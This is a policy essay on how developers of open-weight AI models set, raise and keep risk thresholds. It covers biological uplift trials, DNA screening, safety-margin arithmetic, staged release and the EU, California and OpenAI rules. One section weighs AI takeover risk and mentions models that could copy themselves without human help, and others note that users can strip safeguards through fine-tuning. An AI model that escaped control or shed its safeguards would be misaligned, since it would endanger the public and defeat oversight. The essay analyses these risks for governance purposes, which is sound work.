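*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists misuse and crime among the AI risks that have become tangible. That judgement covers AI in general and rests partly on test results, so it doesn't show how often open models have been used in attacks. The hacking tests make such attacks plausible, especially against small and poorly defended networks. But without reliable attribution, nobody can say how many attacks have used open models or whether the attackers would have failed without them.

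No biological attack appears to have been publicly linked to an open-weight model, but that is weak evidence of safety. If open models raised the chance of a man-made pandemic by 0.3% a year, any given year would still most likely pass without one. Several years without one would therefore do little to distinguish a risk of that size from no risk.

### Reasons for raising a threshold

The laboratory trial is a better reason for developers to change the test scores they treat as warnings than to raise their biological thresholds. A model that does not significantly help novices is below a threshold that requires significant help, so the threshold's wording can stay the same. But outscoring experts on the VCT, for instance, now looks like weak evidence that a model will help a novice in a laboratory.

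A new warning score also needs good evidence, and the trial covered only one generation of models. If a trial found that a model scoring 55 on a hypothetical scale was harmless, that would support raising the warning score from 50 to 55, but not to 70, because nobody had tested a model that capable. A developer releasing open weights would still have to leave a margin below 55 to allow for capabilities that users add later.

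Better defences are a reason to change the threshold, because they reduce the harm a given capability can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends weighing a model's capability, its likely users and the conditions of use against society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It says collective safety work might allow thresholds for open models to rise over time.

Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. Greenblatt thinks much better screening and identity checks could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. In Anthropic's tests, no model produced a design that both worked and got past screening. If nearly all suppliers screened well, a developer would have a reasonable case for tolerating more ability in its open models.

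The case depends on how widely suppliers adopt the checks, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and a pandemic would spread beyond the country where it began. By contrast, an organisation that patches its own software protects itself from hacking even if others don't patch theirs. Greenblatt also expects screening to stop being enough once models can help with research on new biological weapons. Good screening could therefore justify a higher threshold for help with known threats, but not for help with inventing new ones.

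Defences can also get worse. If suppliers later dropped their checks, a company could restore the filters on a hosted model, but weights published under the higher threshold would remain in circulation.

### Rare attacks with very high death tolls

Even a small amount of help matters if it raises the chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He compares this with a world in which only well-protected hosted models have that ability. The figure is an average in which most years would have no such deaths and a few could have millions. In symbols:

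expected deaths per year = added yearly chance of a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million. If open models added a 0.1% chance each year of a similar pandemic, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching his total of 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%. Greenblatt puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%", so part of his total presumably comes from deadlier pandemics or from attacks that inspire others. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people would try.

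A laboratory trial can't supply that number. Suppose amateurs without AI have a 0.1% chance of causing such a pandemic each year, and that models multiply this chance by 1.4, as they may have done for the chance of success on a typical task in the trial. Models then add 0.04 percentage points, or 12,000 expected deaths a year. If the chance without AI is only 0.01%, the same multiplier adds 1,200 deaths. A modest laboratory result can therefore mean a large or a small expected harm.

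Greenblatt puts the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large. He still thinks open release probably does more good than harm, because he is much more worried about AI systems taking over. He thinks open weights make a takeover less likely by letting researchers outside the big companies retrain models and study their inner workings, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

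This argument depends heavily on how large he thinks the later danger is. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 1.6 billion deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open release would need to cut that total by only about one part in 16,000.

An equally small effect in the other direction would double the harm. Greenblatt accepts that open models could also speed up AI progress in general, which he thinks is probably bad. He expects them to reduce takeover risk overall, but says he has not fully justified this. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about its direction.

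There may also be less risky ways to get the safety benefits. Greenblatt concedes that open release would be much less valuable if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their hosted models. Researchers can also study open models below the threshold, so releasing a more dangerous model benefits safety only to the extent that they can learn things from it that they couldn't learn from a safer one.

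Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in risk. He also advises people whose main concern is AI takeover not to campaign against them, partly because open models are popular and opposing them would be politically damaging. He wants developers to test their models properly, keep their promises, filter virology out of the training data and press for better DNA screening. He guesses that filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third.

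In the one substantive reply to his post, a commenter compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which by the commenter's calculation killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023. That would be 2.36 million people a year at today's population, so another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4%. The commenter did not know whether that was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that more formal estimates based on expert surveys existed, but he thought they were not yet public.

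Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about 1.5 times, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly speed up research on biological weapons, but leans the same way. Hosted models may soon speed up progress in AI methods by 1.5 times, judging by Anthropic's November declaration about its AI research threshold. If open models stay four to eight months behind, they could do the same in 2027.

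### Raising a threshold when nothing can be recalled

Trial results arrive more slowly than new models. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. In November 2025, CAISI named Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date. DeepSeek V4 Pro took that position in April 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model in June, and Kimi K3 surpassed it at hacking in July. By the time a trial can justify a higher threshold, the next candidate for release is usually much stronger than any model in the trial.

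The two possible mistakes also differ in whether they can be reversed. A developer that wrongly withholds its weights deprives researchers and defenders of the model for some months, but can still publish once better evidence comes in. It cannot take back weights that it wrongly publishes, so raising a threshold for open models takes stronger evidence than Anthropic would have needed to remove the filters from Opus 4.

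A staged release can provide some of that evidence while the developer still controls the model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer that thinks its biological threshold is too low could use a staged release to run a laboratory trial in which novices use the model before it publishes the weights.

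## Rules for keeping a threshold in place

A threshold protects people from an open-weight model only if the model scores far enough below it on release day to stay below it later. In the invented example, a model that scored 45 against a threshold of 60 later reached 65, because testers had missed 8 points and users added 12 over two years. To avoid this, a developer can set a release limit below the threshold by subtracting an allowance for each source of error or growth.

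### How low a model has to score

highest passing score = threshold − elicitation gap − gains expected over a stated period − test error

Test error is the random variation between one run of a test and the next. If it could be as much as 3 points, the result is

60 − 8 − 12 − 3 = 37

and the model that scored 45 fails by 8 points.

The result depends most on the expected gains. If they double to 24, the highest passing score falls to 25. They could double because users improve the model twice as fast as expected or the developer plans for four years instead of two. The developer has to state the period because weights stay usable indefinitely, and an allowance with no end date would have no limit.

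A hosted model needs a smaller margin because its developer can retest it and add protections as it improves. Most of the 12 points can therefore be left out of the sum, which raises the highest passing score to 49. The developer could host the model that scored 45 with ordinary precautions, but should not publish its weights.

Better testing helps a model pass only if the developer had overestimated the gap. If the estimate was correct and testers find all 8 missing points, the gap falls to zero and the highest passing score rises to 45, but the model now scores 53 and still fails by 8 points.

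Test error is the only one of the four terms that anyone can estimate well today, by running the same test many times. That estimate covers only random variation, so it doesn't show whether the test measures the right ability. Worst-case fine-tuning shows that the elicitation gap is at least a certain size, but no experiment can rule out a larger one. Later gains are even harder to estimate, because nobody appears to have published the repeated tests of older models that would show how fast those models improve.

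Real thresholds are also a problem because they are written descriptions without a score, so no developer can yet calculate its own equivalent of 37. A developer could still publish the tests it relies on, the scores it treats as warnings, the period it plans for and the allowance it makes for each term. Outsiders could then see whether the developer reduced an allowance when it had a promising model.

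### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model on its own servers, then perhaps lets vetted outsiders download it, and finally publishes the weights. The EU's voluntary code for developers of advanced models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), includes staged release among its examples of safety measures.

The hosted stage replaces part of a forecast with a measurement. Suppose the developer hosts the model for a year, retests it with the best new methods and gets 54. Of the 9 points above the first score, 8 are ability that the first test missed and 1 is new. If the developer now expects only 2 more points over the following two years, the total is 54 + 2 + 3 = 59, and it can publish the weights with one point to spare. If users had gained the 6 points a year that the developer first expected, the new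 score would be 59 and the weights would stay private.

Users of a hosted model can build scaffolds for it and run it for longer, but they can retrain it only if the developer allows it. A year of hosted access therefore reveals little about the effects of fine-tuning unless the developer does the fine-tuning. If vetted users can instead download the model, each of them holds a complete copy, and a single leak makes the release public.

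A developer that waited a year to release a model's weights might publish something few people wanted, since the strongest open model changed at least twice between April and July 2026. Commercial pressure will tend to shorten the hosted stage to weeks, which is too short to test a two-year forecast.

### Testing published weights again

A developer, a public institute or any researcher with enough chips could retest published weights every six months, using the latest tools. This would supply the missing figures on how fast models gain ability after release. Retesting is also easier with open models than with hosted ones, which outsiders can no longer test once the developer withdraws them.

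The results come too late to stop the release. If the model that really started at 53 gains 6 points a year, it scores 59 after one year and passes the threshold by eighteen months, with a score of 62. That result warns defenders and gives the developer reason to allow for larger gains in its next model. But the developer has little commercial reason to pay for a test that might show its earlier judgement was wrong, so public institutes are better placed to run these tests.

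Under the EU Code, developers must send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. They must also update a report if a model's abilities change materially through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". That wording covers most of the ways an open-weight model becomes more capable after release.

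But the six-month schedule applies only to a developer's most capable models. It stops applying to an older open model when the developer releases a more capable one, even if thousands of people still use the old weights. The monitoring period also ends when a model is retired from the market, according to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code. A developer that stopped offering the download could argue that its duty to monitor had ended, even though copies already downloaded would still work.

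### Freezing the comparison or capping the total

A relative threshold stops rising if its reference model never changes. "No stronger than the best open model of December 2026" still means the same level of ability in 2028, whatever other companies release in between. OpenAI's biological threshold works this way because its baseline is the tools of 2021.

A frozen reference gets harder to use as it ages, because a fair trial needs a control group that works with the tools of the chosen year. The threshold is also too high from the start if the best open model of December 2026 is already dangerous, since developers can then release equally dangerous models indefinitely. Once much stronger models are in circulation, developers will ask for a later date. Moving the date raises the threshold just as rewriting it would, but at least everyone can see the change.

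A cap on cumulative risk limits how much all releases combined may raise openly available capability. As the series of 2-point releases showed, such a cap amounts to a fixed threshold, so the difficulty is dividing the allowance among developers. If the cap is 10 points and the first developer uses 8, everyone else has 2 left, so the cap rewards developers for publishing first. A developer outside the agreement can also use up the whole allowance.

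### Getting approval for a change

A rule could require a regulator or another independent body to approve any change to a threshold before it takes effect. This is the most direct way to stop a company from rewriting its threshold to fit a model it has already built.

The approving body would have to decide which edits count as loosening. Many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revisions tightened one part and loosened another, and some only made a definition clearer. If every edit needed approval, a company that wanted to tighten its rules after a bad test result would have to wait. One compromise would let clearly stricter wording take effect immediately and hold everything else for review.

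Reviewers would need enough expertise to challenge a leading laboratory. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs who drafted its safety chapter called for the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people, hire faster and offer higher pay.

### Two proposals written for open weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, sorts candidates for release into three zones.

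| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has maliciously fine-tuned | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, restrict access, or host the model while assessing an open release |
| Red | Over a red line for a particular danger | Suspend the release and assess the model again |

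Under the framework, worst-case fine-tuning is a necessary step before an open release, and audits of open models require full access to the weights. Developers should retest the affected parts after a material change to the training, the model's design, its use of tools or how they release it. They should also periodically review whether successive releases have together changed the right threshold.

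All of this is voluntary. Like DeepSeek's policy, the framework leaves the size of the margin to judgement, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions about the same model.

The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best hosted models. Releases that exceed them should get the most intensive evaluation, while releases well below them need only a simplified one. As with DeepSeek's tiers, the same weights need less testing once the best hosted models have improved.

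*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, dates from July 2025 and appeared as a paper in February 2026. It proposes tiers of access and puts the burden of proof on developers, who should open a model only if they have "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated".

The proposal also gives safety institutes and outside experts the job of defining thresholds, and governments the job of enforcing them, so a company could no longer loosen its own threshold. It depends on what counts as credible evidence. *Beyond the Binary* rejects the argument that open models must be safe because nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with one.

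### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

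In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which has terms similar to those of California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind developers in early December 2026.

Following the EU Code is one way for developers to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to order a recall, began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

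| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that brings a model within the law | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^25, under the AI Act |
| Regular review of the framework | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if it may no longer be adequate |
| Duty after a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Record how and why it changed, and send it to the AI Office within five business days |
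| Outside approval of the change | Not required | Not required |
| Safety margin | Not required | Required, but with no set size |

Both laws let a developer raise a threshold if it explains the change, and a weak justification might satisfy the 30-day rule. But publication makes quiet edits risky, because journalists and competitors can compare the new, dated text with the old one.

The Code's rule on margins comes closest to the formula above. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and safeguards that people get around. Developers must also record which foreseeable conditions would overturn their case for release. For open weights, those conditions should include better scaffolds and cheaper computing power.

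A developer needs no outside evaluators and no six-monthly update for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a safe reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on tests of general and dangerous ability, and have no known difference in abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

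The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. This limits creep, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment can't normally serve as the reference for the next model. An open model would struggle to qualify by comparison with a hosted one. If OpenAI had used o3 as the reference for gpt-oss, for example, the scores might have been close enough, but users can strip the safeguards only from gpt-oss.

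Another part of the Code contains a threshold that does drift. A developer need not meet the Code's security requirements for a model "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with public weights, so each stronger open release lets developers protect more of their unreleased models less carefully. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one anyone can download for free, but this holds only if the two models have similar dangerous abilities.

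According to the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider in the EU if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could apply to a company that retrains open weights for biology and publishes the result, though an anonymous group that does the same is harder to find.

The laws may also miss some open models. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, or about 3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. A model trained with that much computing power would not automatically fall under either law, although the Commission can also use other criteria. The Code's chairs worry that the EU's threshold may instead cover too many models. They expected the strictest duties to apply to between 5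 and 15 developers, but warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed 10^25 operations. They suggest updating that threshold, among other remedies.

### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. It accompanies the voluntary Preparedness Framework and repeats much of its wording. But it defines severe harm much more broadly, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

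OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins". Its one example is to treat a model as over a threshold when tests can't rule that out. This allows for uncertainty at the time of testing, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many points to subtract from a threshold to allow for later gains in capability. It also uses the same tiers for hosted and open-weight models.

OpenAI commits to what the law requires for reviewing and changing its framework. It will assess the framework at least once a year and publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of a material update. Two boards within the company's structure oversee these updates, which do not need outside approval.

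OpenAI's wording on repeat tests is slightly looser than the Code's. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its reports, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception omits "materially" and also requires that the model's "affordances", such as its access to tools, have not changed. Changes to open models are often changes in affordances.

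### When published weights turn out to be over the threshold

If a published model moves into the red zone, Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend shifting the response to the wider ecosystem. The platforms that distribute models are an obvious place to start, since they can remove the weights, check who downloads them, and look for modified copies using methods that trace a model to its ancestor. A determined uploader can defeat these methods, and people often republish altered versions without the original restrictions, so removal would mostly stop casual users.

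Governments have some control over the largest models because running them takes many chips. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so just loading the model takes 18 chips. At $4.50 an hour each, that costs $81 an hour, which an organised group can afford. But most such groups would have to rent the chips from a cloud company that could check their identity. At the same half byte per parameter, gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, and nobody can realistically police access to single chips.

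The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* emphasizes cloud services, identity checks and monitoring over denying chips to rivals. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that US export controls have already expanded to cloud computing. Chip controls work more slowly. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), they limit Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open models.

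Export controls on model weights do little after publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A US rule from January 2025, which the government later dropped, covered the weights of very large models, but *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that it exempted any model whose weights were already public.

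Even hosted models have proved hard to restrict. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the difficulty of restricting the models to the availability of similar capabilities elsewhere. If the weights had been published, Anthropic couldn't have switched off the copies people had downloaded.

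The remaining option is to strengthen defences, which work whichever model an attacker uses. For hacking, a developer could give software makers early access to a stronger hosted model so that they can find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. For biology, governments could require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Both measures take months or years, so it is better to start them before the release than to wait until a repeat test reveals the problem.

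### What strict rules would cost

A margin of 23 points blocks every model that scores between 37 and 60, including some that would never have become dangerous. Researchers and defenders would lose useful models, especially in hacking, where developers can't filter out the dangerous ability as easily as in biology. This is a good reason to set the margin separately for each field.

Developers could also justify a smaller allowance by measuring how much older models' abilities have risen instead of guessing. If retests showed that biological ability usually rises by 4 points in two years, the allowance of 12 would be larger than necessary, and the highest passing score would rise to 45. Until someone runs those tests, a developer that chooses a small allowance has no measurements to show that it is large enough.

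A harder objection is that one country's rules may send users to less careful suppliers. Lawfare reports that after the June controls, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the US defence contractor Palantir urged customers to consider open weights. Those customers feared losing access overnight. A safety margin doesn't create that risk, but a company that can't get a model from one supplier because of the margin will still look for another. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would probably stifle American developers and do little about foreign risks.

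The objection is weak against SB 53 and the Code's changelog rules, which require explanations but don't block releases. It is stronger against a large mandatory margin in one country, especially if a foreign open model already scores higher than the models the rule would block. Such a margin would protect people mainly if it held back the world's strongest open model or other countries with leading developers adopted it too.
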